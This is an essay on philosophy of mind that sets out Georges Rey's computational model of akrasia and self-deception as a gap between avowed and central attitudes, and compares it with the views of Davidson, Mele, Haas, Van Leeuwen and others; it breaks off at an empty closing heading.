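# Georges Rey's Computational Account of Akrasia and Self-Deception

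## The two puzzles and Rey's model of a divided mind

Akrasia, or weakness of will, is acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgment of what is best. For example, a woman with an early meeting judges that she ought to go to bed and knows that nothing is stopping her, but she starts another episode of a television series. Self-deception is the motivated acceptance of a claim despite having strong evidence against it. Allison, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), wants her daughter not to have learning difficulties and believes that the girl has none, although most of the evidence she has suggests otherwise. Nearly everyone recognises both failings, at least in others, but philosophers have found it hard to explain how either is possible.

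Georges Rey is a philosopher of mind at the University of Maryland who treats thinking as a kind of computation. He defends the possibility of machine minds, including in a reply to John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which holds that a computer could follow rules for handling Chinese symbols without understanding Chinese. In 1988 he published "Toward a Computational Account of Akrasia and Self-Deception" in a collection edited by Brian McLaughlin and Amélie Rorty. Its central idea is that the attitudes people sincerely profess and the attitudes that drive their behaviour are different states, which usually match but sometimes do not.

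### Why akrasia and self-deception look impossible

Socrates denied that akrasia happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* quotes his declaration, in Plato's *Protagoras*, that no one who knows or believes another possible course to be better "will ever continue on his present course". Donald Davidson (1970), in *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?*, brought out why the denial is tempting. Each of these statements, lightly paraphrased, seems true:

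- If a person judges that it would be better to do x than y, she wants to do x more than she wants to do y.
- If she wants to do x more than y and believes herself free to do either, then she will do x if she does either of them intentionally.
- People sometimes do y intentionally while judging that x would be better and believing themselves free to do x.

The first two statements together rule out the third. The woman on the sofa judges that going to bed is better, so they imply that she wants to go more and will go. But she stays where she is. Anyone who thinks she is a real case of akrasia has to reject one of the first two statements or conclude that "judges" refers to two different things.

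Another question is how anyone knows what an akratic person judges. Sergio Tenenbaum, in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, notes that philosophers often assume she would sincerely assent to the judgment. He adds that people who assent may be self-deceived or confused, or may change their minds. Sincere assent is therefore weaker evidence of what someone judges than it looks.

Self-deception raises its own difficulties if we model it on deceiving someone else. A liar knows that a claim p is false and intentionally gets a victim to believe p. If one person plays both parts, she believes p as the victim and not-p as the liar. This is the static puzzle. People often hold inconsistent beliefs without noticing, since they can believe p and believe not-p without ever putting the two together and believing "p and not-p". But it seems impossible to hold both beliefs consciously at the same moment.

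The dynamic puzzle is how anyone could come to deceive herself. A liar's plan works because the victim doesn't know about it. A self-deceiver would have to carry out a plan to make herself believe something she knows is false, and fall for it even though she knows it is a trick.

One solution is to spread the process over time. An official destroys the records of his illegal dealings and plants false diary entries, expecting to forget that he did so. A year later he reads the diary and concludes that he is innocent, so he never holds the two beliefs at once. But most self-deception doesn't work this way. The philosopher Alfred Mele gives the example of an academic who still thinks her article is excellent while she reads the accurate criticisms in the rejection letter.

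Other philosophers divide the mind, so that one part deceives and another is deceived. In Amélie Rorty's version, the deceiving part has its own beliefs, desires and intentions, while Davidson requires only a boundary between the conflicting attitudes. A common objection is that these proposals invent a division to solve the puzzle. William Talbott calls a division "innocent" if it is already needed to explain ordinary behaviour, and such divisions escape the objection. Mele avoids divisions. On his view, Allison's wishes bias how she handles the evidence, which leads her to a false belief. She does not intend to deceive herself, and she need not believe the unwelcome truth.

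Rey keeps the idea that the self-deceiver has the unwelcome belief and that the mind is divided. But he changes the account of what self-deception produces, and he takes the division from a general theory of how minds work.

### Thinking as computation

According to the computational theory of mind, thinking consists of operations on internal representations. A computer shows how this could work without anything mysterious inside. Suppose a machine stores two strings of symbols, "if it rains, the street gets wet" and "it rains", and follows the rule that whenever it finds a string of the form "if A, B" together with a string A, it writes down B. The machine then writes "the street gets wet". It can do this just by comparing the shapes of symbols, without understanding what rain is. Yet whenever the two stored sentences are true, the new one is also true, because the machine's designer chose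 a rule that preserves truth. The theory proposes that brains do something similar in their own code, with far more rules and sentences. PhilArchive lists Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, a standard statement of the idea, among the chapter's references.

The theory also explains propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a content, such as believing that it will rain or wanting it to rain. On the computational view, both states involve a representation with the same content, but the mind uses it differently in each. The representation counts as a belief if perception and inference produced it and reasoning uses it as a premise. It counts as a desire if it sets a goal, so that the mind looks for actions that would make it true. If a farmer wants dry hay and believes that rain is coming and that barns keep hay dry, these states together lead the farmer to bring the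 hay in.

What people ordinarily call belief has at least two jobs in this picture. It feeds the reasoning that moves the body, and it supplies the answer when somebody asks. One stored representation could do both jobs, but nothing in the theory requires it. Machines offer plain examples of the alternative. A heating system can show a target of 20 degrees on its display while the controller works towards 23, because the number on the display and the number that runs the boiler sit in different places. Normally one setting fixes both. When they differ, there is no contradiction in the machine, only two registers with different effects. (A display does not avow anything, of course, and the comparison goes no further than that.)

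### Central and avowed attitudes

This outline of Rey's 1988 model is reconstructed from his later restatements and other philosophers' summaries. It starts from the two jobs just described.

A central attitude is a belief or preference that drives a person's reasoning and non-verbal action. An avowed attitude is one she is disposed to affirm sincerely, whether or not it drives anything else. Neil Van Leeuwen, a critic of this approach, describes avowal in *The Product of Self-Deception* (2007) as a tendency to affirm something verbally, in private as well as in public, without the connections to non-verbal action that belief normally has. The philosopher Robert Audi holds a version of the same view, and *Against The Deflationary Account of Self-Deception* credits him with defining avowal as a disposition to affirm verbally. Because the affirming can be private, a person can run through an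 avowal silently and take it for the whole of what she thinks.

Rey (2009) distinguishes self-deception from lying in *Meta-atheism*, an essay arguing that many people who profess religious belief are self-deceived. A liar says something that he consciously knows he would not avow if he were being truthful, whereas a self-deceived person sincerely avows something he does not genuinely believe. Rey judges what people genuinely believe by "objective evidence of their states and behavior". Suppose a friend asks Allison in confidence how her daughter is doing. Allison says "fine" and tells herself the same. She means it, so asking her to be honest would not change her answer. But if she also finds a reason to miss every meeting with her daughter's teacher, and changes the subject whenever other parents bring up reading, she is behaving like someone who expects bad news.

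The two kinds of attitude agree in most people on most subjects. Someone who centrally believes that it will rain says so when asked and takes an umbrella. Rey observes in a comment on Peter Carruthers's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011) that people usually act in keeping with the attitudes they remember having.

A person's avowals can diverge from their working expectations because factors that have no bearing on whether p is true can still affect whether the person affirms p. *Meta-atheism* lists several. Thoughts are hard to put into words, and speakers adjust what they say, and even what they think, to the demands of an audience. People may also be impulsive or pig-headed, want p to be true, be loyal to a family or a party, or dislike retreating from a public stand. Any of these can shape an avowal without changing the person's working expectations.

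On this account, the word "judges" in Davidson's statements about akrasia has two readings. If the woman on the sofa only avows that bed would be better, it does not follow that she wants it more in the sense that moves her to act. Her central preference at that hour is for the next episode, and she acts on it. Her action is therefore consistent with the laws connecting preference with action, even though it goes against a judgment she sincerely makes.

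The same distinction solves the static puzzle. Allison centrally believes that her daughter has difficulties and avows that she has none. These states differ in kind and in their effects, so Allison does not have to hold two contradictory beliefs of the same kind while fully aware of both. Rey prefers to say that self-deception produces an avowal and no genuine belief, but he writes that "nothing turns on this" and can imagine others calling the avowal an oddly compartmentalised sort of belief. He does insist that the person knows better at some level.

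The model resolves the dynamic puzzle less completely. The encyclopedia's entry on self-deception points out that if self-deception produces something other than belief, a person may be able to bring it about intentionally without paradox. Allison only has to become someone who sincerely affirms what she knows to be false, not someone who believes it, and fear or love can bring that about without any plan. But she must still fail to notice what is going on, because an avowal that she recognised as a comfort would stop being sincere. Rey acknowledges this when he writes that he regularly practises self-deception in several areas of his own life, and that for it to work he mustn't dwell on the fact for too long. So the model doesn't require Allison to believe a known falsehood on purpose, which is impossible. It requires only a lapse of attention, though that lapse still needs explaining.

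### Evidence that people misreport their own minds

Talbott's test is whether a division of the mind explains anything besides self-deception. Rey's division passes if people give mistaken accounts of their own minds even when they have nothing to hide from themselves, and two experimental papers from the 1970s suggest that they do.

*Meta-atheism* cites Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) for the view that people exaggerate how well they know themselves. Nisbett and Wilson described studies in which researchers, under the guise of a consumer survey, asked shoppers to judge the quality of articles laid out in a row. In one, 52 people chose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and virtually everyone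 said no when asked directly whether it could have made a difference. A companion study with four different nightgowns and 378 people also found a bias to the right.

This result is less secure than its fame suggests. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, object that position may have affected choices only indirectly. A shopper who goes through the stockings from left to right, and switches to the next pair whenever it seems at least as good as the last, will tend to choose a pair on the right. If she then says that she chose on quality, she has described her reasoning correctly.

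*Dual Processes in Reasoning?* by Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans (1974), which Rey cites in the chapter, is harder to answer in that way. Wason and Evans used a puzzle of Wason's in which four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible faces are, say, B, L, 3 and 7, and people are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether a rule is true. If the rule is that a card with a B on one side has a 3 on the other, the right answer is B and 7, because only a B paired with some number other than 3 would break the rule. Most people choose B and 3. If the rule is instead that a card with a B does *not* have a 3 on the other side, most people still choose B and 3, which is now the right answer. They seem to pick the cards that the rule mentions, regardless of what the rule means.

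Wason and Evans had the same people attempt both versions and write down their reasons. With the negative rule, people tended to explain, correctly, that a B together with a 3 would prove the rule false. With the affirmative rule, they explained that the same pair would prove it true. People who got the negative rule first and whose explanations seemed to show a full grasp of the logic generally did not apply it to the affirmative rule. If their written reasoning had produced their choices, they should have applied it to both. Wason and Evans concluded that one process selected the cards and another constructed a justification to fit the selection.

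Both studies support half of what Rey needs to show. They make it plausible that different processes lead people to act and to explain their actions, and that the explaining processes can draw on their own material. But the studies do not reveal a hidden belief that conflicts with a professed one; nobody in the shop, for example, centrally believed that stockings further to the right were better.

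A third body of work comes closer. Carruthers, a colleague of Rey's at Maryland, draws on experiments in which psychologists induce people to write an essay against their own opinion, for example in favour of raising university tuition. Some writers are led to think they have little choice, while others sign a line saying they are taking part freely. Afterwards, the writers who think they chose freely report a changed attitude, often a much weaker opposition to the increase. The others do not, although the arguments in the two sets of essays are typically similar in quality. If the experimenter first asks how important the issue is, the free-choice writers call it trivial, though they rated it highly a few weeks before. They then report their old opposition unchanged, because calling the issue trivial has already relieved their discomfort about the essay.

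Carruthers concludes that these people have not changed their minds before they answer. Writing the essay freely makes them feel that they have done something bad, and saying that they never much minded the increase makes the feeling go away. In effect, he describes an avowal that changes with a motive while the underlying belief stays the same, which is very close to Rey's structure. The conclusion has critics, and it rests on an inference about what the writers believe at the moment of answering. In the discussion that followed Carruthers's essay, Fernandez remarked that, by the same reasoning, defence lawyers should come to report that their clients are innocent, which would be surprising.

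Carruthers also argues that people have no special access to their own attitudes, which Rey rejects. On Carruthers's view, people interpret themselves as they interpret others, from behaviour and circumstances, and their only advantage is that they can also hear their own inner speech and see their own mental images. Rey (2013), in *We Are Not All 'Self-Blind'*, defends a modest power of introspection. He suggests that the mind consists of many sub-routines, some of which tag their outputs, much as a computer marks a file to show which program made it, and that people introspect by attending to patterns of these tags. He grants that the question is empirical and that people make many mistakes.

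Rey's main argument is that without introspection, people would have little evidence about their own attitudes. Suppose someone lies awake with an ache in her leg, an advertising jingle and images of Paris in her head, and then suddenly remembers a trivial encounter with a neighbour. She is doing nothing that anyone could interpret, yet she can say with some confidence that she is looking forward to Paris and resents the neighbour. Rey doubts that she could reliably infer this from the aches and images alone. He thinks the essay writers may have ignored their tags because they wanted to seem less bad, which is "familiar enough self-deception". He argues that such errors no more prove that people lack introspection than failing to notice something in plain view proves a defect of eyesight. He also concedes that inattention is so far only a possible explanation of the errors, and that nobody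 has shown it to be the actual one.

In a 2011 exchange on the National Humanities Center website, Carruthers replied that Rey needs to explain what the tags are for, and that the theory is hard to reconcile with the large experimental literature on how people judge the sources of their own memories. Neither has figures for how often people are right about their own passing thoughts. Rey knows of no studies, and Carruthers calls it an open question whether people are more reliable about themselves than about others.

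The 1988 model is compatible with either view, since Rey and Carruthers both accept that sincere reports sometimes miss what a person believes. But they differ on what Allison could do if a patient friend pressed her to attend to what she thinks. If Rey is right about tags, she could find the belief that keeps her away from the teacher and say it, whereas if Carruthers is right, she could only infer it from the meetings she missed, as her friend does.

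## The dieter: acting against one's avowed judgment

A dieter stands at a canteen counter and can have either a slice of cake or a bowl of fruit for the same price. He tells the friend beside him that fruit is the better choice, and he means it. Then he takes the cake. In Rey's model, his attitudes might look like this (the numbers are invented for illustration):

| Option | Central value | Avowed ranking |
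|---|---|---|
| Cake | 7 | second |
| Fruit | 5 | first |

The central values measure how strongly taste, hunger, health and everything else combined pull him toward each option. The process that selects an action compares 7 for the cake with 5 for the fruit, and he reaches for the cake. The process that produces speech uses the avowed ranking, so he says "fruit". Neither process has malfunctioned. The avowed ranking needs no numbers because, however warmly he affirms it, it does not itself affect his choice.

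This has consequences an observer could check. If the friend lectures him about sugar and he fully agrees, he will say more firmly that fruit is better and still take the cake, unless the lecture also changes the central values. But if a price rise lowers the central value of cake by 3, he will take the fruit, although his stated opinion is the same as before. Watching him at the counter for a week would therefore predict his lunch better than interviewing him.

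Rey's model also handles a case that delay discounting, a standard economic treatment of temptation, has trouble explaining. People tend to value a reward less the longer they must wait for it, so a diner can prefer a good night's sleep to a heavy dessert at noon, then prefer the dessert at nine. In the Brains Blog's roundtable discussion *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, Nora Heinzelmann points out that this describes a preference that changes over time. On this account, a diner who orders dessert while telling her friends that she really prefers the sleep is either ordering half-heartedly or being insincere. In Rey's model she can order wholeheartedly and speak sincerely, because her order and her remark express different attitudes.

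### Has the model explained akrasia away?

The difficulty is that 7 is more than 5, so the dieter got what he most wanted, in the only sense of wanting that moves him. He wanted it before he mentioned fruit. Socrates would conclude that he never really thought fruit was better, and so would the moral philosopher R. M. Hare, whose *Freedom and Reason* (1963) *Toward a Computational Account of Akrasia and Self-Deception* lists in its references.

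The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Hare's argument. The function of "I ought to do a" is to guide conduct, so it must entail an answer to the question "What shall I do?" Only a command to oneself, "Let me do a", answers that question. Anyone who sincerely assents to such a command carries it out, if the time has come and he is able to. So someone who could have taken the fruit but took the cake did not, in the fullest sense, judge that he ought to take the fruit. Hare explained apparent counterexamples by saying that some people, like Medea in the grip of her emotions, are unable to do what they think they ought, and that others use "ought" in what he called an inverted-commas sense, to report what most people or the recognised authorities would say.

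Rey's dieter fits neither description, because nothing prevents him from taking the fruit and he is stating his own judgment rather than reporting what nutritionists think. He would repeat it in private. So Rey can reply that Hare overlooked people who endorse a judgment in the first person without being moved by it. As with self-deception, Rey does not need to insist on a label. A critic may refuse to call the avowal a judgment, but the conflict between what the dieter sincerely affirms and what he does still needs explaining.

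This answers the charge that the model turns the dieter into a hypocrite. It is less successful with a case of Michael Bratman's. Sam is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine, although he has to be up early with a clear head. A friend asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he doesn't. His reasons for abstaining are obviously stronger, so he thinks it would be best to abstain, yet he is still drinking. Sam has weighed his reasons and drawn the conclusion they support. But a central attitude, by definition, drives both reasoning and non-verbal action. Sam's view that he should abstain governs his reasoning but not his drinking, so it is neither a mere avowal nor a central attitude.

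A similar problem arises if the dieter asks his partner not to keep cake in the house. If his avowal leads him to ask, then it causes non-verbal action. If a central concern for his health leads him to ask, then he has central attitudes both for and against eating cake, and the main conflict is between those. Rey could accept the second description and add preferences about preferences to his model. He cites Richard Jeffrey's "Preference among Preferences", and a dieter who centrally prefers cake could also centrally prefer to prefer fruit. Eating the cake would then conflict with a central preference as well as with his avowal. But most of the explanation would now come from the structure of his central attitudes, and little from the gap between them and what he avows.

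Eugene Chislenko (2016), in *Intention and Normative Belief*, treats the judgment as a genuine belief. On his view, the akratic person believes both that he ought to eat the cake and that he ought not to, and acts on one belief while holding the other, often more strongly or reflectively. This accounts well for Sam's reasoning, but it attributes contradictory beliefs of the same kind to one person, which Rey's distinction was meant to avoid.

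Other philosophers accept that some apparent cases of akrasia aren't real. Neil Levy, in the Brains Blog roundtable, suspects that many people who seem to act against their best judgment are wrong about what that judgment is. They learn what they think from what they are disposed to say, and they may mistake a judgment about health or morality for one about everything that matters to them. The dieter, for example, may think only that fruit is healthier. Levy adds that no single mechanism explains every case, and that people probably can't tell the cases apart by introspection.

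Rey's model is most convincing as an account of the cases Levy describes. On a strict definition, an akratic person acts against a belief she consciously holds at the time, so the dieter is akratic only if his avowal counts as a belief, which Rey prefers to deny. So Socrates was more or less right about people like the dieter. Sam seems different, and Rey has not shown that no such people exist.

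### Weakness and compulsion

Rey also cites Gary Watson's "Skepticism about Weakness of Will" (1977). Watson accepts that people knowingly act against their better judgment, but he doubts that they could have done otherwise. He questions the common view that a weak person could have resisted the temptation and a compulsive person could not. If a weak drinker could have resisted, he asks, why didn't she?

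Alfred Mele (2005), in *Weakness of the Will*, explains how Watson reaches his answer by elimination. The drinker cannot have chosen not to resist, because that would mean changing her judgment that she ought not to drink. Nor can she have thought resistance not worth the effort, because in judging it best to abstain she already judged the effort worthwhile. If she misjudged how much effort she would need, she made a mistake, which is a different fault from weakness. The only remaining explanation is that she was unable to resist. Watson therefore distinguishes weak people, who have failed to develop normal capacities for self-control, from compulsive people, whose desires would defeat even someone who had those capacities.

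Rey's distinction between two kinds of attitude blocks the first step of this argument. The dieter can choose not to resist, since that choice depends on his central values and leaves his avowed ranking unchanged. He thinks that fruit would be better, shrugs and takes the cake. The step is open to doubt even without Rey's distinction. Mele imagines a boy, Alex, who judges it best to cut his palm for a blood-brother ceremony and chooses to do so. As the knife nears his skin, he stops, because he hates the idea. He gives up his choice without changing his mind about what is best, and he is annoyed with himself. Wall (2009), in *Akrasia and self-control*, also denies that someone who chooses not to act on a judgment must always have changed it.

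The distinction is much less useful for separating weakness from compulsion. A compulsive hand-washer may sincerely say that he ought to stop, and go on washing. If washing has a central value of 7 and stopping has 5, he fits the same description as the dieter. Raising the 7 to 70 wouldn't show that he is compelled, because a very thirsty person also has an overwhelming preference for water and still drinks it freely.

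Whether someone is compelled seems to depend on how easily the outcome could have been different. If a friend bets the dieter that he can't choose fruit, and the bet adds 3 to fruit's central value, fruit wins by 8 to 7. Levy describes a woman who watches Netflix when she thinks she ought to be writing a paper, and who would have worked if someone had paid her or if there had been less to watch. If no ordinary incentive would stop the hand-washer, there is good reason to call him compelled. Rey can adopt this test, but it concerns only how central values respond to incentives, not what a person avows.

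Avowals might matter more on a different view of compulsion. In *What is the Difference Between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?*, August Gorman argues that a compulsive person acts on a desire in order to be rid of it, not because she approves of its object. A weak-willed person would, on reflection, give the desire some weight for a reason other than being rid of it. The dieter counts as weak-willed by this test, since he will readily say that the taste of cake matters, though less than his health. To represent this, the model would need avowed weights as well as an avowed ranking. It would also have to treat those weights as accurate, but Rey's point is that avowals can mislead. A drinker who denies getting anything out of drink would then count as compelled merely because he deceives himself.

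### Davidson's unfinished judgment

Davidson's own solution was to distinguish judgments relative to some consideration from unconditional ones. Reasoning about what to do starts from relative judgments: in light of the taste, cake is better; in light of his health, fruit is better. The dieter can combine these into the judgment that, all things considered, fruit is better. But this judgment is still relative to everything he thinks relevant, and it does not logically entail the unconditional judgment that fruit is better.

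The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the dieter to Hercule Poirot, who can say that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard did it. Davidson's principles connecting judgment with desire and desire with action apply only to unconditional judgments. The dieter never judges unconditionally in favour of fruit, so he can take the cake without violating the principles.

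Davidson can also explain what is wrong with acting against one's own judgment. He holds that a rational person follows the principle of continence, which requires performing the action judged best on the basis of all available relevant reasons. The dieter has a reason to eat the cake, namely its taste, but by his own reckoning he has no adequate reason to eat it instead of the fruit. Rey's model has no comparable principle. It describes a person whose speech and choice draw on different states, and that mismatch is not in itself irrational.

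On the other hand, Rey can describe people whom Davidson must rule out. Sam says flatly that it would be best to abstain, not just that his reasons favor abstaining. Davidson has to insist that Sam hasn't reached that conclusion, which makes his position uncomfortably like Hare's. Rey can accept Sam's remark as a sincere, unqualified avowal, even if he has trouble with Sam's reasoning.

Rey's model also does not settle which of the two attitudes is wiser. Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, who has always thought she should finish a doctorate in chemistry. Emily discounts her growing restlessness and unhappiness, though they are signs that the work doesn't suit her. If she quits on impulse, she violates the principle of continence, yet Arpaly argues that she acts rationally. In Rey's terms, Emily's central attitudes may have reflected evidence that she left out of her avowed judgment.

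### Several decision systems

Julia Haas's *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will* (2018) starts from the neuroscience of decision making. As she explains in the Brains Blog roundtable, the evidence suggests that at least three partly independent systems guide choice. A hardwired system makes us automatically approach attractive things and withdraw from unpleasant ones. A habitual system stores the value of actions learned from experience. A deliberative system represents the options and their consequences, much like a decision tree. Each system partly evaluates the options and estimates how accurate its evaluation is. The system with the highest estimated accuracy then directs the choice, even if another system predicts a better result.

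Suppose the dieter has eaten cake in this canteen every Friday for years, and his doctor has just told him to stop. His deliberative system predicts a value of 8 from fruit and 6 from cake, while his habitual system predicts 3 from fruit and 5 from cake. Because the canteen is so familiar, the habitual system has an estimated accuracy of 0.9, against 0.7 for the deliberative system. These figures are also invented. The habitual system therefore directs the choice, and he takes the cake while recognising that fruit would be better.

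Haas also describes a kind of akrasia that doesn't involve habit. If something very attractive appears early in the decision tree, the hardwired system can cut off the branches that don't contain it. She applies this to J. L. Austin's story of taking two portions of an ice-cream bombe at a college dinner. Austin insisted that people often give in to temptation calmly, "and even with finesse". Haas can agree, because someone who is no longer considering the alternatives need not feel any struggle.

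Haas's account goes further than Rey's model in two respects. Rey takes the dieter's 7 for cake as given, while Haas can explain why cake wins on this occasion and predict when akrasia is likely, such as when one important fact changes in a familiar setting. She also better preserves the dieter's judgment, because it comes from a system that often controls what he does and so is more than something he is disposed to say.

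Haas's account has its own difficulties. In the same roundtable, the psychologist Agnes Moors argues that evidence for habits of this kind in humans is weak, and cites a series of five experiments that failed to induce them. She thinks that most struggles with temptation are contests between goals, and that people don't always recognize the winning goal, such as relief from stress. This view is close to Rey's. Zina Ward, another contributor, objects that Haas counts too much as akrasia. Someone who sets out for a friend's party and absent-mindedly drives to work is under the control of habit, but she isn't weak-willed. Rey can explain how she differs from the dieter. Her central preference is still for the party, so she will turn round when she notices her mistake, whereas the dieter knows what is on his plate and keeps eating.

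*Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, which defends a similar model of several systems, concludes that once one system has won, people act on their strongest desire, barring accidents. On this view, they can control very strong desires but not the strongest. If so, Watson's challenge also applies here, because it is hard to see how the dieter could have resisted once habit had won.

Rey's clearest advantage over Haas is that he can explain what people say about their own judgments. Haas assumes that a person's judgment comes from the deliberative system, and she gives no separate account of what the person says about it. A man might sincerely tell everyone, including himself, that he would rather have fruit than cake because he would like to be that sort of man, even though all three of Haas's systems favour cake. On Haas's account he is not akratic, and what he says is left unexplained.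 Rey can explain it as an avowal that serves his wish to be that sort of man, and the same explanation extends to people who deceive themselves about much more serious matters.

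## The patient and the believer: self-deception as avowal without belief

In 1982, Robert Audi described Ann, a woman dying of cancer. She knows more medicine than most people and has seen her own long decline, but no one has told her outright that she will not survive, and she keeps her doctor from discussing her prospects. She talks of recovery and makes plans for the distant future. She seems sincere, but she speaks with too little conviction or too much, and depression or anxiety often follows. Porcher quotes the passage in *Can anosognosia vindicate traditionalism about self-deception?* as an example of self-deception, a familiar phenomenon that philosophers still cannot agree how to define.

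On the avowal view, Ann believes that she is dying but avows that she will recover. The belief is unconscious but still affects what she does, which is why she keeps her doctor off the subject. Like Allison, she has only one belief about the matter, and an avowal that conflicts with it. Her low spirits also make sense, since talking about recovery brings her close to the subject she is avoiding.

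Audi and Rey differ on what must accompany the avowal, though philosophers usually treat them as holding the same view, as Porcher (2014) does in *Is Self-Deception Pretense?*. Van Leeuwen's 2013 entry in *The International Encyclopedia of Ethics* quotes Audi as saying that the avowal ordinarily exists alongside knowledge, or at least true belief, that the avowed claim is false. Rey requires the person to believe that the claim is false, but this belief need not be true. He says that his theory of religious self-deception does not entail atheism, so a self-deceived person could avow something true. If Ann's tumour were about to shrink unexpectedly, she would still fit Rey's description but not Audi's. Rey also uses the distinction between avowal and belief to explain akrasia.

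### Two minds, two beliefs or one

On David Pears's account, Ann would contain a second agent, a subsystem organised like a person that forms around the belief that she will recover. It wants the rest of Ann to share this belief and knows that she won't if her awareness of her decline intervenes, so it stops that from happening. Porcher reports that Mark Johnston questions how part of a person acquires the skills to deceive the rest, why it would want to, and how it knows what is best for the person to believe.

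Donald Davidson's account requires much less than Rey's. Ann has evidence that makes her think she is probably dying, and this thought motivates her to bring about the opposite belief. She then has two beliefs of the same kind, kept apart by a boundary in her mind. Drawing that boundary is the irrational step. She is also ignoring the requirement of total evidence, a principle from the philosophy of science that people should favour the hypothesis best supported by everything relevant they know. Rey's account needs a boundary too, but Ann does not have to draw it, because everyone's speech and action already depend on partly separate processes.

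Alfred Mele thinks that Ann could be self-deceived while holding only the false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions he considers jointly sufficient for self-deception. Applied to Ann, the original four are that her belief in recovery is false, that her desires bias how she treats the evidence, that this bias causes the belief, and that her evidence favours the opposite conclusion. In 2012 Mele added two conditions, that she consciously thinks there is a significant chance she is dying, and that she reached her belief by reflective reasoning she wrongly considers sound.

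Mele also explains why wishes distort some beliefs and not others. People test a claim more strictly when wrongly accepting it would be worse for them. If Ann wrongly expects to recover, she may feel that she has lost little, but if she wrongly concludes that she is dying, she gives up her plans needlessly. So she demands much stronger evidence that she is dying than that she will recover.

The main dispute is about why she avoids the doctor. Someone who believed she was getting better would have no reason to dread a prognosis. Eric Funkhouser and others conclude that self-deceivers must believe the unwelcome truth, or they would not know what to avoid. But Mele can reply that a strong suspicion is enough, and nothing in Audi's description rules this out. Porcher describes a case that is harder for Mele to explain. An oncologist ignores his own unmistakable symptoms of cancer and deflects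 his family's questions, yet he drafts a will and writes to distant friends and relatives, hinting at farewell. A cautious man might draft a will on a suspicion, but people don't usually say goodbye unless they expect to die.

In a 2010 article on his differences with Audi, Mele suggests that they may disagree partly because they understand deception differently. If being deceived just means being mistaken, on the avowal view Ann is not deceived about her illness. Rey can answer that she is mistaken about her own mind, because she thinks she believes what she tells herself. Ordinary usage is unlikely to settle the matter. *Self-Deception: A Case Study in Folk Conceptual Structure* (2024) documents competing intuitions about self-deception among people with no stake in the philosophical debate.

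### The business woman's loan

The oncologist's actions follow his hidden belief. Neil Van Leeuwen objects that in other cases people act on what they have deceived themselves into thinking, so the product of their self-deception seems to be a belief after all. His argument in *The Product of Self-Deception* (2007) begins with an account of what beliefs do, which Vorano summarises in *El producto del autoengaño* (2023). On this account, a belief guides action in any context where its content is relevant, whereas a hypothesis guides action only during an inquiry. Beliefs also control other kinds of thought, for example by determining what a person expects to happen if a hypothesis is true.

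In one of Van Leeuwen's 2007 cases, a father has deceived himself into thinking that his son is clever. He supposes that the boy's next school marks will reflect his ability, so he predicts good ones. When the marks are poor, he probably decides that marks don't measure intelligence. He has used his view of the boy to make a prediction and then to reject a hypothesis, as he would use a belief.

This case is not decisive, because the father has only said and thought things. Avowals can support further avowals, so he might keep up the whole chain of reasoning while centrally expecting the boy to fail. A decision not to hire a tutor would be stronger evidence of belief. Van Leeuwen's encyclopedia entry describes a parent who makes this mistake about a son's mathematics. Rey could still reply that hiring a tutor would amount to admitting that the boy needs one, so a father who wanted to go on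 avowing that his son was clever would have a motive not to hire one.

In the same entry, Van Leeuwen gives an example that is harder for the avowal view to explain. A businesswoman sees signs that her company will fail, but she maintains that things are picking up and takes out a loan because she expects profits soon. She also avoids her accountant. The avowal view easily explains why she avoids him, since she believes at some level that he has bad news. But taking out the loan is a non-verbal action, and it seems to depend on a claim that she is supposed to avow without believing.

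The loan's terms determine whether taking it shows that she believes the claim. Suppose, to use invented figures, that she centrally gives the company a 10 per cent chance of surviving with the loan and none without it, and that its survival would be worth £200,000 to her. If only the company is liable for the debt, the loan gives her a 10 per cent chance of gaining £200,000 and costs her nothing more if the company fails, so she could borrow even while expecting it to fail. But if the bank demands her £200,000 house as security, she has a 90 per cent chance of losing £200,000 and only a 10 per cent chance of gaining that amount. If she signs calmly on those terms, the natural explanation is that she really expects the profits.

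So Van Leeuwen's objection works against a strict version of the avowal view, which holds that self-deception affects only speech and conscious thought. But it does not show that every self-deceiver resembles the woman who pledges her house. The oncologist seems to fit the avowal view better than she does, and self-deception may not always produce the same state.

Vorano finds a difficulty in Van Leeuwen's own position. In 2014, Van Leeuwen added a further test for what he calls factual belief: it tends to disappear when it conflicts with the evidence, whether or not the person wants it to. Someone who thinks the cat is outside stops thinking so on hearing a miaow from the basement. The father's opinion of his son survives the poor marks, so by this test it is not straightforwardly a factual belief. Vorano prefers to distinguish how beliefs ought to respond to evidence from how they actually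 do, which would allow a stubborn, irrational belief to count as a belief. That would help Van Leeuwen's original case against Rey, but only if Van Leeuwen gives up defining belief purely by how it behaves.

### Schechter's defence

Elizabeth Schechter (2024), in *Avowing the Avowal View*, defends Audi and Rey against a different worry, that Ann cannot be sincere when she says she will recover if the evidence has led her to believe she is dying. Schechter answers that people can be sincere by asserting what they are committed to believing, even when it contradicts what they believe in the most basic sense. Ann is genuinely committed to believing that she will recover. She stands by her statement and would presumably accept that it obliges her to reject the claim that she is dying.

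This is a good account of why Ann is not a liar. It also explains why a self-deceiver argues when challenged, instead of shrugging as someone caught in a white lie might. But it does not by itself explain the businesswoman's loan, because being committed to believing that profits are coming is different from relying on them.

A defender could extend Schechter's idea to actions. The business woman has told her staff, her family and herself that trade is improving, so she may accept a bank loan to stay consistent with that commitment. This explanation is plausible for many public decisions, but it gives the commitment a regular influence on non-verbal action. The more influence a defender allows it, the less the commitment differs from the belief that Van Leeuwen says she has.

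### Do believers believe?

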